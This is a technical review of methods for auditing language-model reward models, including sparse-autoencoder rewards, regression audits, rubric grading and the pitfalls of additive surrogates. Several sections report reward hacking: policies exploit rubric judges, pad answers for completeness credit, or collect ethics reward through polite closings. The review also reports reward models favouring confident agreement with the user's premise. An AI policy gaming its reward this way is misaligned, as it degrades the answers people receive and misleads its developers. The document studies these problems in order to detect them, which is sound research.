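The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. An auditor can therefore list every term that contributed to a score.

On RewardBench 2, a test in which reward models have to pick out the better responses, the additive form did not appear to cost accuracy:

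| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, largest version | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| Same design with a random encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B, an ordinary reward model | 70 billion | 72.2 |
| SARM, smaller versions | 2.0 and 2.7 billion | 62.5 and 64.2 |

More than two-thirds of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from one of the six categories, which tests questions with several equally good answers. Skywork scored slightly higher on factuality and safety. The random encoder's lower score suggests that the autoencoder's features are useful beyond the capacity they add.

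SARM is additive in its own features, but not in properties such as length. Lengthening an answer may change dozens of activations at once, so there is no length curve to inspect. An auditor who wanted one would have to fit a surrogate, as with any other reward model.

The descriptions can also mislead. GPT-4o described feature 60427 as about communication, privacy and ethical considerations, and SARM gives it a positive weight. The texts that activate it include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions. A policy might therefore be able to earn some of the reward for ethics by ending its answers politely. This is a particular concern for SARM because it calculates the score from the internal state at the response's last token.

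*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a sparse autoencoder, but selects 256 directions related to preferences and feeds them into a small network with 512 hidden units. The network's inputs are interpretable, but it can combine them in any way, so an auditor cannot split the score into one contribution per direction.

### Exploiting a readable reward

Rubric rewards, which developers now use to train policies, show what can go wrong with an additive reward under optimisation. A rubric is a checklist of criteria with weights. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

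reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where sₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise.

Anyone can read the weights, but a policy can learn to satisfy the judge instead of the criterion. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* grades the policy's responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge doesn't make the gap between their scores grow, so a growing gap is a sign that the policy is exploiting the training judge.

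Better judges solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy beat the original model when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the responses without the rubric. The rubric rewarded completeness, and the policy's answers became wordier, less relevant and less accurate. An additive reward does not penalize a policy for losing a quality that has no term in the sum.

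A policy can also exploit the addition itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose factual accuracy has a weight of 4 and six minor criteria have a weight of 1 each. An accurate answer that meets one minor criterion scores 0.5, while an inaccurate one that meets all six scores 0.6. With an additive reward, a developer can at least find this problem before training by comparing the weights. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. But the value of meeting one criterion then depends on whether the response meets the others in its group, so the reward is no longer additive in the individual criteria.

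## What have feature-by-feature audits of language reward models found?

There is little direct evidence, because nobody appears to have published a neural additive model or an explainable boosting machine fitted to a language reward model's scores. The closest study of the scores themselves, *SEAL*, uses a linear regression on features that are nearly all yes-or-no. The closest study that allows curved relationships predicts how reliably a reward model ranks two responses correctly, not what scores it gives them. OpenAI's ARGO instead summarises a reward model's choices as written criteria.

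### SEAL

Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, each with 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant trained the first on three datasets that cover summaries, answers to questions and instructions. It trained the second on the same data plus HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations. The conversations in a pair differ mainly in the assistant's last response, and a person has marked the better one. The comparison roughly shows what training on HH-RLHF changed.

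GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation on 19 properties. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, which Revel and colleagues call "spoiler" features, included eloquence, sentiment, refusal and insults. Revel and colleagues had first tried scales from 1 to 3, but the labels were inconsistent, so they mostly used yes-or-no questions. They then fitted each reward model's scores with

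score ≈ a(pair) + Σ βⱼ × (1 if the response has feature j, otherwise 0).

The constant a is the same for both responses in a pair, so each coefficient β depends on pairs whose labels differ. To deal with features that overlap too much, they calculated a variance inflation factor for each one,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the feature's variation that a linear regression on the other features reproduces. They dropped any feature with a VIF above 5, which means that the others reproduce more than 80% of it. Dropping a feature makes the remaining coefficients more stable, but they also absorb part of its effect.

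The published table has 15 coefficients, including these:

| Feature | Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step towards positive | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The first model scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other labels, while the second scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher. A difference in scale between the models cannot explain this change of sign. It could explain the fall in the eloquence coefficient, but the two models' scores cover similar ranges, about 14 and 15 points wide.

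A feature's influence on the ranking depends on both its coefficient and how much the feature differs between responses. Harmlessness has about twice the coefficient of helpfulness, but its label differs less between the responses people chose and those they rejected. Chosen responses were labeled harmless 94.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for rejected ones. For helpfulness, the figures were 78.2% and 70.3%. As a result, harmlessness accounts for about 0.10 points of the average gap between chosen and rejected responses, and helpfulness for about 0.09.

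The negative coefficients for coherence and honesty are odd, because people chose coherent and honest responses slightly more often than they rejected them. Overlap between the labels seems a more likely explanation than the second model actually penalising these qualities, though it may do so. Few incoherent responses are also helpful, and the coherence coefficient depends heavily on such cases. An auditor could read the pairs that contain them before drawing any conclusion.

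Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's agreement with the human choice from 57% to 74% of pairs, although 8% of pairs went from right to wrong. Revel and colleagues also derived preferences from GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. These matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues suggest that noisy human choices are partly responsible for the low agreement. Another possibility is that the language models share a bias that the annotators don't have.

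### What yes-or-no features hide

Replacing the linear regression with a neural additive model would change almost nothing for yes-or-no features. Such a feature has only two values, so its shape function is a single difference in height, which β already gives. Only sentiment has more than two levels, so a curve could show whether the step from negative to neutral is worth more than the step from neutral to positive.

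The information is lost earlier, when a graded property is reduced to a yes-or-no label. Suppose a little warmth raises a response's score by one point and gushing lowers it by the same amount. If both count as "warm" and are equally common, the coefficient for warmth is zero, and the auditor would conclude that warmth makes no difference. In 73% of the HH-RLHF pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Those pairs contribute nothing directly to estimating the two coefficients, even where one response was clearly more helpful.

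The regression also has no interaction terms. A refusal is usually right when someone asks for help with a crime and wrong when someone asks for a recipe, but *SEAL* gives refusal a single coefficient, 0.61, which averages over both kinds of request. A neural additive model without pairwise terms would have the same problem.

### A non-linear audit

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) come closest to fitting curves in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and COMMUNITY with 137,000. For each dataset, they trained the same model on 25 different subsets, so that 20 copies had seen any given pair and five had not. They compared how much probability the two groups gave to the human's choice. If only the copies that had seen the pair got it right, those copies had memorised it instead of applying a general rule.

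Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response, including its complexity, emotions, politeness and flattery, and added information about the users and the models that wrote the responses. A small neural network predicted the copies' accuracy from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. For copies not trained on the pair, it accounted for 52% of the variation in accuracy on PRISM and 38% on COMMUNITY. Some of the remainder is probably noise, since each accuracy figure is an average over only five copies.

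On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response, even when people had chosen the simpler one. They had to memorise those exceptions, as well as cases in which people preferred a refusal. On PRISM, where the responses came from 21 language models, the best predictor of accuracy was which model had written each response. Fein and colleagues likewise found that reward models favour the styles of particular language models. The three flattery features contributed little overall.

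These results support the idea that reward models use simple features as shortcuts, but they are not an additive audit. The network can combine features freely, so the effect of length may differ between two responses of the same length. Verhoeven and colleagues summarised its predictions with Shapley values. Averaging those values at each length would produce a curve, but adding up such curves for all the features would not necessarily reproduce the network's predictions. The outcome is also accuracy rather than reward score. If a reward model gives longer answers a bonus, its accuracy rises where people chose the longer answer and falls where they chose the shorter one. This pattern shows that there is a bonus, but not how many points it adds.

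### Adding features to a reward model

Instead of explaining an existing reward model, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, built features into new ones. They used length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. With h for the language model's internal representation of the text and f for the four features, their reward is

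score = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h × f).

The second term is an additive model with straight lines. The third lets the effect of each feature depend on the text. Training on HH-RLHF with ten different language models, they found that the features raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.10 in every case. For the best model they also tested the features separately:

| Inputs | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
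| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

In the table, the four separate gains in AUC add up to 0.16, while the joint gain is 0.10, which suggests that the features partly duplicate one another. Oprea and Bâra conclude instead that the features have weak effects on their own but matter through their interactions. The table doesn't show this, but it doesn't rule out interactions either, because AUC can't exceed 1 and gains become harder to achieve as it rises. Removing the third term from the formula and retraining would be a better test, but their comparison doesn't include it.

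The evidence for weak separate effects comes from human choices, not from the reward model's scores, so it cannot establish how much the trained model relies on any feature. On average, chosen responses were only about three words longer than rejected ones, and refusal rates and similarity scores were almost the same in both groups. These averages compare one feature at a time and could plausibly hide effects that cancel out, because HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests for help with attempts to obtain something harmful.

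The weight φ on a feature also captures only part of its effect, because the language model can detect length and toxicity directly from the text. An auditor would still need to fit a surrogate to the finished model's scores.

### Labelling the features

Oprea and Bâra classify 72% to 73% of HH-RLHF responses as refusals. Revel and colleagues, using GPT-4 Turbo as the labeller, found 4.8% in the same dataset. The two studies evidently use "refusal" to mean different things, and a detector that flags nearly three-quarters of responses probably reacts to wording that is common in ordinary answers. An auditor who saw only a coefficient labelled "refusal" could not detect this problem.

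Labels from different language models can also disagree. Revel and colleagues relabelled 1% of their data with two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The labels largely agreed on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. For sentiment and eloquence, some pairs of labellers were uncorrelated. The fall in the eloquence coefficient from 1.40 to 0.81 therefore depends on GPT-4 Turbo's eloquence labels, and another labeller might have produced different numbers. The two reward models can still be meaningfully compared because both regressions use the same labels.

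In *SEAL*, GPT-4 Turbo also judged the quality of the human's vocabulary, which accidentally provides a check on the labels. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this label should normally be the same for both and cancel. But its coefficient is 0.21, more than nine standard errors from zero. Apparently GPT-4 Turbo sometimes judged the same human text differently, perhaps because a better response made the whole conversation look better. This effect could also inflate the coefficients of other positive qualities. Other auditors could deliberately include a feature like this, since any effect it shows must come from the labelling.

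Small labelling error rates distort the estimates for rare features most. Suppose 1% of responses contain an insult and the labeller gets 1% of all responses wrong, at random. About half of the responses it flags will then contain no insult, so the estimated penalty for insults will be about half its true size. In *SEAL*, 0.4% of chosen responses and 1.1% of rejected ones were labelled as containing an insult. A person could estimate reasonably well how many of those labels were mistakes by checking a few hundred flagged responses.

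### Features missing from the list

*SEAL* has no length feature. Eloquent answers may well be longer, so the eloquence coefficient could include some of the effect of length. Revel and colleagues chose their features by reading the dataset and experimenting with labels, and they acknowledge that this approach does not find spoiler features systematically.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of human ratings, shows that a list of features can miss the most important one. It compares people's survey answers about what they value in AI responses with what they rated highly. Length had the strongest association with ratings, but the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for the same increase in lists and headings. Features outside the survey explained at least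 as much of the variation in ratings as those based on its questions.

The same study also shows that a precisely estimated coefficient may explain little. The length coefficient is about 18 times its standard error, but all the text features together raised the share of variation explained within conversations only from 19.5% to 25.6%. Weights fitted to the first turn of each conversation correctly predicted which of two later responses a person would prefer only 54.8% of the time.

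The usefulness of a given list of features also depends on the task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* used three training environments. A harmfulness rating was the main predictor of reward in one environment and almost useless in another, which simulated therapy conversations. Hedging and deflection had the strongest effects of the linguistic features in the therapy environment.

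Some newer methods search for features instead of starting from a list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them repeatedly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. A script can then count the extra spaces, and an additive model can include that count as a feature.

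Proposed features still need testing. *RewardExplainer* also learns from the results of its own add-and-remove tests. This improved its proposals considerably, but only 38% to 48% of the proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the language model that wrote the explanations. A plausible explanation of why one response scored higher is therefore more likely than not to be wrong or unconfirmed.

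### ARGO

ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, searches for a whole set of written criteria at once. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, give a fixed language model, the judge, a rubric and ask it to compare two responses. They look for the rubric that makes the judge's preferences most similar to the reward model's. For each pair, the reward model's score difference gives a probability p that the first response is better, and the judge gives a probability q. The objective is to minimise the average KL divergence between them, which for two options is

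p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The penalty is 0.02 if the reward model gives 55% and the judge 45%, but 1.76 if they give 90% and 10%. The search therefore concentrates on pairs where the reward model has a strong preference. Arbitrary shifts between prompts cancel here too.

A second language model writes the rubrics. In each round, this model produces several candidates, and the judge applies each one to a set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce rubrics more like the best ones, and its instructions for the next round include feedback on what worked.

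Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two of OpenAI's reward models. One had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. For the general population, the final rubrics matched the reward model's choice in about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' own choices reached about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than a reward model's scores.

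If score gaps are roughly normally distributed, an additive surrogate would need a fidelity of about 53% to agree with the reward model in 76% of pairs. But the judge would often agree with the reward model even without a rubric, since both tend to prefer relevant and competent answers. The 76% therefore reflects both the rubric and the judge's own preferences.

According to the rubrics, the general-population reward model gave higher scores to answers that confidently confirmed the user's premise. It also favoured concrete output, such as code or a list of names, which one rubric describes as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It penalised caution and refusals to guess. The expert model put more weight on accuracy and exact compliance with instructions. It penalised menus of extra options and claims to have done something impossible, such as sending an email, and gave higher scores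 to refusals of fewer than 60 words. The two models were trained and tested on different prompts and responses, so these differences do not come only from the two groups' preferences.

ARGO also revealed a problem in a reward model for web pages that was trained on people's judgements of how the pages looked. The rubrics gave more weight to content and layout than to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

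Sodhi and colleagues mention two main limitations. ARGO produces one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse when different tasks need different standards. They also do not know whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training a policy with the edited rubric would remove the unwanted behaviour.

Another limitation is that the search scores the rubric as a whole, so a line about confident tone could stay in the rubric because the other lines are useful, even if it contributes nothing. An auditor could delete one line at a time and measure how far agreement falls, but overlapping lines would hide each other's effects, much as correlated features do in an additive model.

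### Curves and written criteria

A length curve shows how much the reward changes, for example by half a typical gap when a response goes from 300 to 600 words. A criterion such as "proportional length, minimal extras" gives only a direction, but it can express that the right length depends on the request, which a single length curve cannot.

The two also differ in how they combine features. In an additive model, an auditor can add up the contributions and see how much of the score they reproduce. Some of ARGO's rubrics for the expert model had explicit percentage weights, and earlier ones had rules that capped the score after a serious fault. The later and more accurate rubrics mostly dropped the weights and caps and left the judge to combine the criteria. An auditor can read these criteria but can't see how the judge weighs them against each other, such as when it compares a confident but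 slightly inaccurate answer with a careful one.

Written criteria are more useful for discovering features, while curves are more useful for measuring them. An auditor could therefore run ARGO first, turn each criterion into a separate rating, and combine the ratings with features that a script can count. An additive model fitted to the reward model's scores would then show how much each feature contributes after accounting for the others. The preference for refusals under 60 words would be a good place to start, because a curve of score against length, fitted only to refusals, could show whether the score drops near 60 words.

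## When do the fitted curves mislead?

An additive surrogate can reproduce most of a reward model's scores and still have the wrong curve for a particular feature. This can happen when two features are correlated, when an important feature is left out of the surrogate, when the effect of one feature depends on another, or when the fitting method is biased toward curves of a certain shape.

### Concurvity

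Concurvity occurs when one feature's curve can be nearly reproduced by adding up curves of the other features. The model can then raise that curve and lower the others with almost no change in its predictions. In the length-and-lists example, the score is 1.0 L + 0.5 K, where L is length and K is list use. Suppose a surrogate swaps the slopes, with 0.5 for length and 1.0 for lists. If length and list use have a correlation of 0.95, the surrogate still reproduces 98.9% of the variation in the score. At a correlation of 0.6, it reproduces only 89%, so the mistake is much easier to detect.

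The variance inflation factor from the *SEAL* audit measures this problem for straight lines. With two features whose correlation is r, the factor is 1/(1 − r²), which is about 1.6 at r = 0.6 and about 10 at r = 0.95. The slopes' standard errors grow with the square root of this factor, so an auditor would need about 6.6 times as many responses at 0.95 to estimate the slopes as precisely as at 0.6.

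A table of correlations between features can miss concurvity. Suppose the features include length and how far each response's length is from the average. If lengths are symmetric around the average, these two features have zero correlation, but a V-shaped length curve reproduces the second feature exactly. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained a neural additive model on two features related in this way, with a target equal to the second one. The features were uncorrelated, but the model's learned contributions from them had a correlation of 0.92.

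*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) extends the variance inflation idea to curves. It proves that if ρ is the highest correlation between any curve of one input and any curve of the other, the average squared error in one curve is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the average squared error in the sum of the two curves. If ρ is 0.95 and the sum is typically off by 0.1 points, a single curve could be off by up to 0.32 points.

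Siems and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

λ × average of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)| over all pairs of features.

One test of the penalty on correlated contributions used house prices in California districts, with 60 random starts for each version of the model. The penalty reduced the average correlation between contributions from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. It nearly flattened the curves for population and number of households, which had been large and mostly cancelled each other. Median income was largely unrelated to the other features, and its curve hardly changed. Feature importances also varied less between runs, although for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, some runs assigned most of the importance to one feature and some to the other.

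This penalty is risky in a reward audit, where both correlated features may really affect the score. When the curves are straight lines, shrinking one slope doesn't change their correlation, so the penalty stays the same until that slope reaches exactly zero. In the example, a strong penalty would therefore set the slope for lists to zero and give length a slope of 1.3, even though the reward model uses lists. Pfeuffer and colleagues point out more generally that methods which decorrelate contributions estimate what is left of a feature's direct effect after removing everything the other features can predict, rather than the direct effect itself.

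Uncorrelated contributions can also be hard to interpret. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to a score equal to the smaller of two features minus a tenth of each. The features had a correlation of 0.9. Increasing the penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions, but they still depended on each other non-linearly.

Bayesian error bands leave the curves alone and report the uncertainty instead. For this purpose the bands have to allow for trade-offs between curves, which the standard bands of Bouchiat and colleagues do not. They do compute some of the missing information for another purpose. To find candidate interactions, they fit a second approximation that includes the correlations between the networks' output weights, and rank pairs of features by

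½ log [1 / (1 − correlation²)].

With two straight-line curves, the expression in square brackets is the variance inflation factor. Length and lists could therefore rank near the top just because they are correlated, even if the score is exactly additive. An auditor could use the same correlations to widen the error bands.

When length and lists have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference between their slopes is more than six times that of their sum. The auditor can then report their combined effect with confidence, but the split between them remains uncertain. To separate the two effects, the auditor needs responses in which the features vary independently, such as long answers without lists.

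### Omitted features

If the auditor leaves list use out of the example, the length slope stays at its marginal value of 1.3, because no later round of backfitting can correct it. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the same happens with curves of any shape. Adding data doesn't remove the error. With 10,000 independent responses, the 95% interval for the length slope is about 1.29 to 1.31, which excludes the correct value of 1.0. In Pfeuffer and colleagues' simulations, the error from an omitted feature also persisted as the training set grew. High fidelity doesn't rule out the error either, since length alone reproduces 91% of the variation in this example.

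Measuring the missing feature and adding it to the model corrects only part of the error if the measurement is noisy. If half the variation in the measured list use is random error, the length slope falls from 1.3 to 1.18 instead of 1.0. The problem matters most for qualities such as correctness, which an auditor often has to measure with a language model's ratings.

An auditor could also add a network that reads the whole response, hoping to capture everything they forgot. Pfeuffer and colleagues tested a similar combination on brain scans. They resampled the data so that age was associated with heavy drinking, then trained networks to predict heavy drinking from the scans. On test data without this association, the AUC was about 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on balanced data. Adding age as an input during joint training did not separate the effect of age from that of the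 scan. Refitting the final layer with age included recovered most of the drop in AUC, but only when they trained that layer on different data from the rest of the network. In a reward audit, a network that reads the text could likewise learn part of the length effect that belongs in the length curve.

When the missing feature is unknown, the auditor can at least limit the damage it could do. Suppose one omitted feature has a straight-line effect, a correlation q with length and no correlation with the other listed features. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of s, the omitted feature can change the length slope by at most

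s × |q| / √(1 − q²).

The shift reaches the limit when the omitted feature accounts for all the unexplained variation. With length as the only listed feature, s is 0.4. An omitted feature with a correlation of 0.6 could then shift the slope by up to 0.3. List use shifts it by exactly that much. A correlation of 0.9 would allow a shift of 0.83. If the auditor can rule out correlations that strong, the length effect must be at least partly real.

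### Interactions

Suppose half the prompts ask for essays and half ask factual questions. Suppose also that for each standard deviation of length, the reward model adds one point to essays and subtracts one point from factual answers. If length varies equally in both groups, the best-fitting length curve is flat and explains none of the variation in scores, although length affects every score. With 70% essays, the slope becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is wrong for both kinds of prompt.

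The simplest fix is to fit a separate length curve for each prompt type. The auditor can also add a pairwise term for prompt type and length. This term does not cancel when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, because the two responses differ in length.

To use either remedy, the auditor first has to suspect the interaction. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proposes a test that takes two data points, swaps the value of one feature between them and compares the model's four outputs. For responses one standard deviation above and below the average length, the test gives

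f(essay, long) − f(essay, short) − f(factual, long) + f(factual, short) = 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4.

The test always gives zero for an additive model. An auditor can't swap the lengths of two real texts without changing anything else, so they would apply the test to an unrestricted model fitted to the measured features, such as the one used to help interpret fidelity.

A large measured interaction may contribute little to the fit. When Di Cecco trained a network on the California housing data with a small penalty on this measure, the penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. The network had evidently learned many interactions that barely improved its accuracy. The size of a feature's interactions early in training also poorly predicted how much of them remained under a stronger penalty, with an average rank correlation of 0.25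 over 20 runs on four datasets. It is therefore safer to keep a pairwise term only if it improves the fit on held-out prompts.

When features are closely related, even a term that improves the fit may be the wrong one. If standardised list use always equals standardised length, the terms L × K, L² and K² are identical on the audit data. But they give different predictions for a long answer without lists, which a policy might later write. Kuskova (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, describes the same problem in time-series models and argues that it comes from the range of the observed data, whatever the type of network.

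### Purification

Once a model contains pairwise terms, an auditor can no longer read its single-feature curves on their own. Suppose a reward model gives one point to responses that have both a list and a heading, and nothing to the rest. One way to write this is as a single pairwise term with no separate effect for either feature. If lists and headings are independent and each appears in half of the responses, the following version gives exactly the same scores:

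| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 |
| List | +0.25 if present, −0.25 if absent |
| Heading | +0.25 if present, −0.25 if absent |
| Pairwise term | +0.25 if both or neither are present, −0.25 otherwise |

In the first version, lists have no effect of their own, while in the second they add half a point on average. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) choose the second in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, because they count something as an interaction only if no sum of single-feature effects can express it. Their algorithm, which is the purification step in NODE-GAM, moves averages from the surfaces to the curves. They prove that it converges, and a single pass is enough if all combinations of feature values have equal weight.

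Purification can greatly change how a model looks. In one model of California house prices, the surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until purification removed this artefact. In models that predicted COMPAS scores, purification changed the strength of several single-feature effects and reversed the direction of some.

The result also depends on the distribution of responses used for the averages. If only 10% of responses have headings, a list adds 0.1 points on average instead of 0.5, even though the reward model is the same.

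Purification doesn't restore an effect that is missing from a flat curve. In the essay example with equal numbers of essay and factual prompts, the average effect of length is zero, so the whole effect stays in the pairwise term. With 70% essays, purification gives the length curve a slope of 0.4, and the pairwise term adjusts that slope by +0.6 for essays and −1.4 for factual answers. The auditor has to add the curve and the pairwise term to recover the actual slopes of 1 and −1.

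### Prompt-free and prompt-related rewards

The essay example is a case of a broader question about how much a reward model's preference between two responses depends on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the score gap between two responses into two parts:

gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap.

Mao and colleagues say on their conference poster that the prompt-free gap reflects which response the reward model would prefer if the prompt were unknown. To compute it, they score the same two responses under many prompts and find the number that, when subtracted from every gap, makes the average predicted preference exactly 50%. If the gap is 3 points under one prompt and 1 point under another, equally likely prompt, the prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. In the essay example,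 a long response scores 2 points higher than a short one when the prompt asks for an essay and 2 points lower when it asks a factual question, so the prompt-free gap is zero.

Before computing this split, Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts in two training datasets with randomly chosen ones and rescored the responses with QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model. The gaps stayed centred around their original values. This is worrying because a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another. It also means the prompt-free part can dominate a reward model's preferences.

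A reward model was also trained on data in which people had chosen the longer response in 80% of pairs. The prompt-free gap soon favoured longer responses, even in pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. When training prioritised pairs with small prompt-free gaps, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

The split shows an auditor how much a list of response features could miss. If every feature can be measured from the response alone, like length or list count, an additive surrogate predicts the same reward gap between two responses for every prompt. A large prompt-related part would be a reason to add pairwise terms or features that depend on the prompt, such as correctness.

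The split can also mislead, because Mao and colleagues give more weight to prompts that are likely to have produced the two responses. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced them, the split counts the whole gap as prompt-free, even if that prompt strongly affected the reward model's scores. They also acknowledge that an additive split may not suit every reward model, and they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

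### Disagreement between fitting methods

Two additive models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still lead an auditor to opposite conclusions. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several fitting methods on ten datasets. On the COMPAS data, used to predict reoffending, splines showed a strong effect of race. A greedy version of the explainable boosting machine, which always updates the most useful feature instead of taking each in turn, showed almost none. The fused lasso, which penalises changes in a curve and so tends to produce flat stretches, gave a flat curve for the length of a defendant's stay, while the spline rose steeply. The three models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745.

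Nobody knows the true curves in real data, so Chang and colleagues also took the features of six real datasets and generated outcomes from five kinds of additive model. They then measured how closely each method recovered the known curves. In the table, recovery is each method's score under the least favourable kind of model, averaged over the datasets. A score of 0 matches the worst method in the comparison, and 100 matches the best.

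| Method | Average AUC on real data | Worst-case recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.866 | 38 |
| XGBoost with one split per tree | 0.866 | 52 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35 |
| Fused lasso | 0.864 | 54 |
| Greedy boosting machine | 0.862 | 23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20 |

The first four methods are almost equally accurate but differ considerably in how well they recover the curves. Each also tended to do best on data generated by a model of its own kind. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, partly because splines blur sudden changes. But trees can also produce sudden changes that aren't real. In intensive-care data, the boosting machine's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. When Chang and colleagues instead generated outcomes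 from a smooth spline, the tree-based methods still showed sudden changes at 175 and 225.

An auditor can check a suspicious feature of a curve in the same way. If the boosting machine shows a drop at 800 words, the auditor can use the smooth spline curves to compute artificial scores for the same responses, add noise, and refit the boosting machine to these scores. If the drop appears again, it is probably an artefact of the method.

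When two features are correlated, the greedy method tends to give most of the credit to the stronger one. This is a particular problem for audits, because the effect of lists on a reward model's scores could end up in the length curve. Accuracy would not reveal this; for example, removing race from the standard boosting machine raised its overall loss on the COMPAS data by only 0.1%. A method that visits every feature in turn is therefore better for finding weak effects.

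Newer results suggest that the disagreement comes mainly from the methods' different penalties and shortcuts. On the California housing data, Di Cecco obtained mean squared errors of 0.380 with backfitting, 0.388 with a neural additive model and 0.395 with a network that was first penalised for interactions and then made exactly additive. The methods that converged produced largely the same curves. Combining separately fitted marginal curves gave a much higher error of 0.499.

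Agreement between runs of a single method is weaker evidence, because every run of a method such as the Gaussian-process version by Zhang and colleagues has the same bias toward smooth curves.

Models that use different features can also fit about equally well. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* gives an artificial example in which the outcome depends directly on three features. A neural additive model with those three had an error of 0.528. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one of them with a feature that influenced it but did not directly affect the outcome, the error rose to 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between runs. They recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

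A reward audit could report the range of each effect over all models that fit nearly as well as the best one. In the length-and-lists example, suitable models could be all pairs of slopes that reproduce at least 99% of the variation in the score. If the correlation between length and lists is 0.6, the length slope lies between 0.83 and 1.17 and is always steeper than the list slope. If the correlation is 0.95, the length slope lies between 0.53 and 1.47, and some of the models give lists the steeper slope, so the auditor cannot tell which feature matters more.

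## How can one check that the reward model responds to the feature itself?

A curve fitted to existing responses shows an association between a feature and the reward model's score, but that association may come from other features that the auditor did not measure. To check whether the model responds to the feature itself, the auditor can change only that feature in a response and compare the scores of the two versions.

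### The paired test

1. Take responses to prompts that the auditor did not use to fit the surrogate.
2. Edit one feature of each response, for example by lengthening it from 300 to 600 words, and keep the content the same.
3. Score both versions under the same prompt and subtract.
4. Compare the average change with the surrogate's prediction, Σ [fⱼ(edited) − fⱼ(original)].

The surrogate's predicted change is summed over every listed feature, because an edit may change several. Suppose an auditor lengthens 200 responses from 300 to 600 words. The length curve rises by 0.5 typical gaps over that range, and extra list items in the longer versions add 0.1 on the list curve, so the surrogate predicts a rise of 0.6. The actual rise averages only 0.2. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.06, so chance does not explain the shortfall. The curves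 probably include the effect of an omitted feature that accompanies length in natural responses but stayed the same in the edits.

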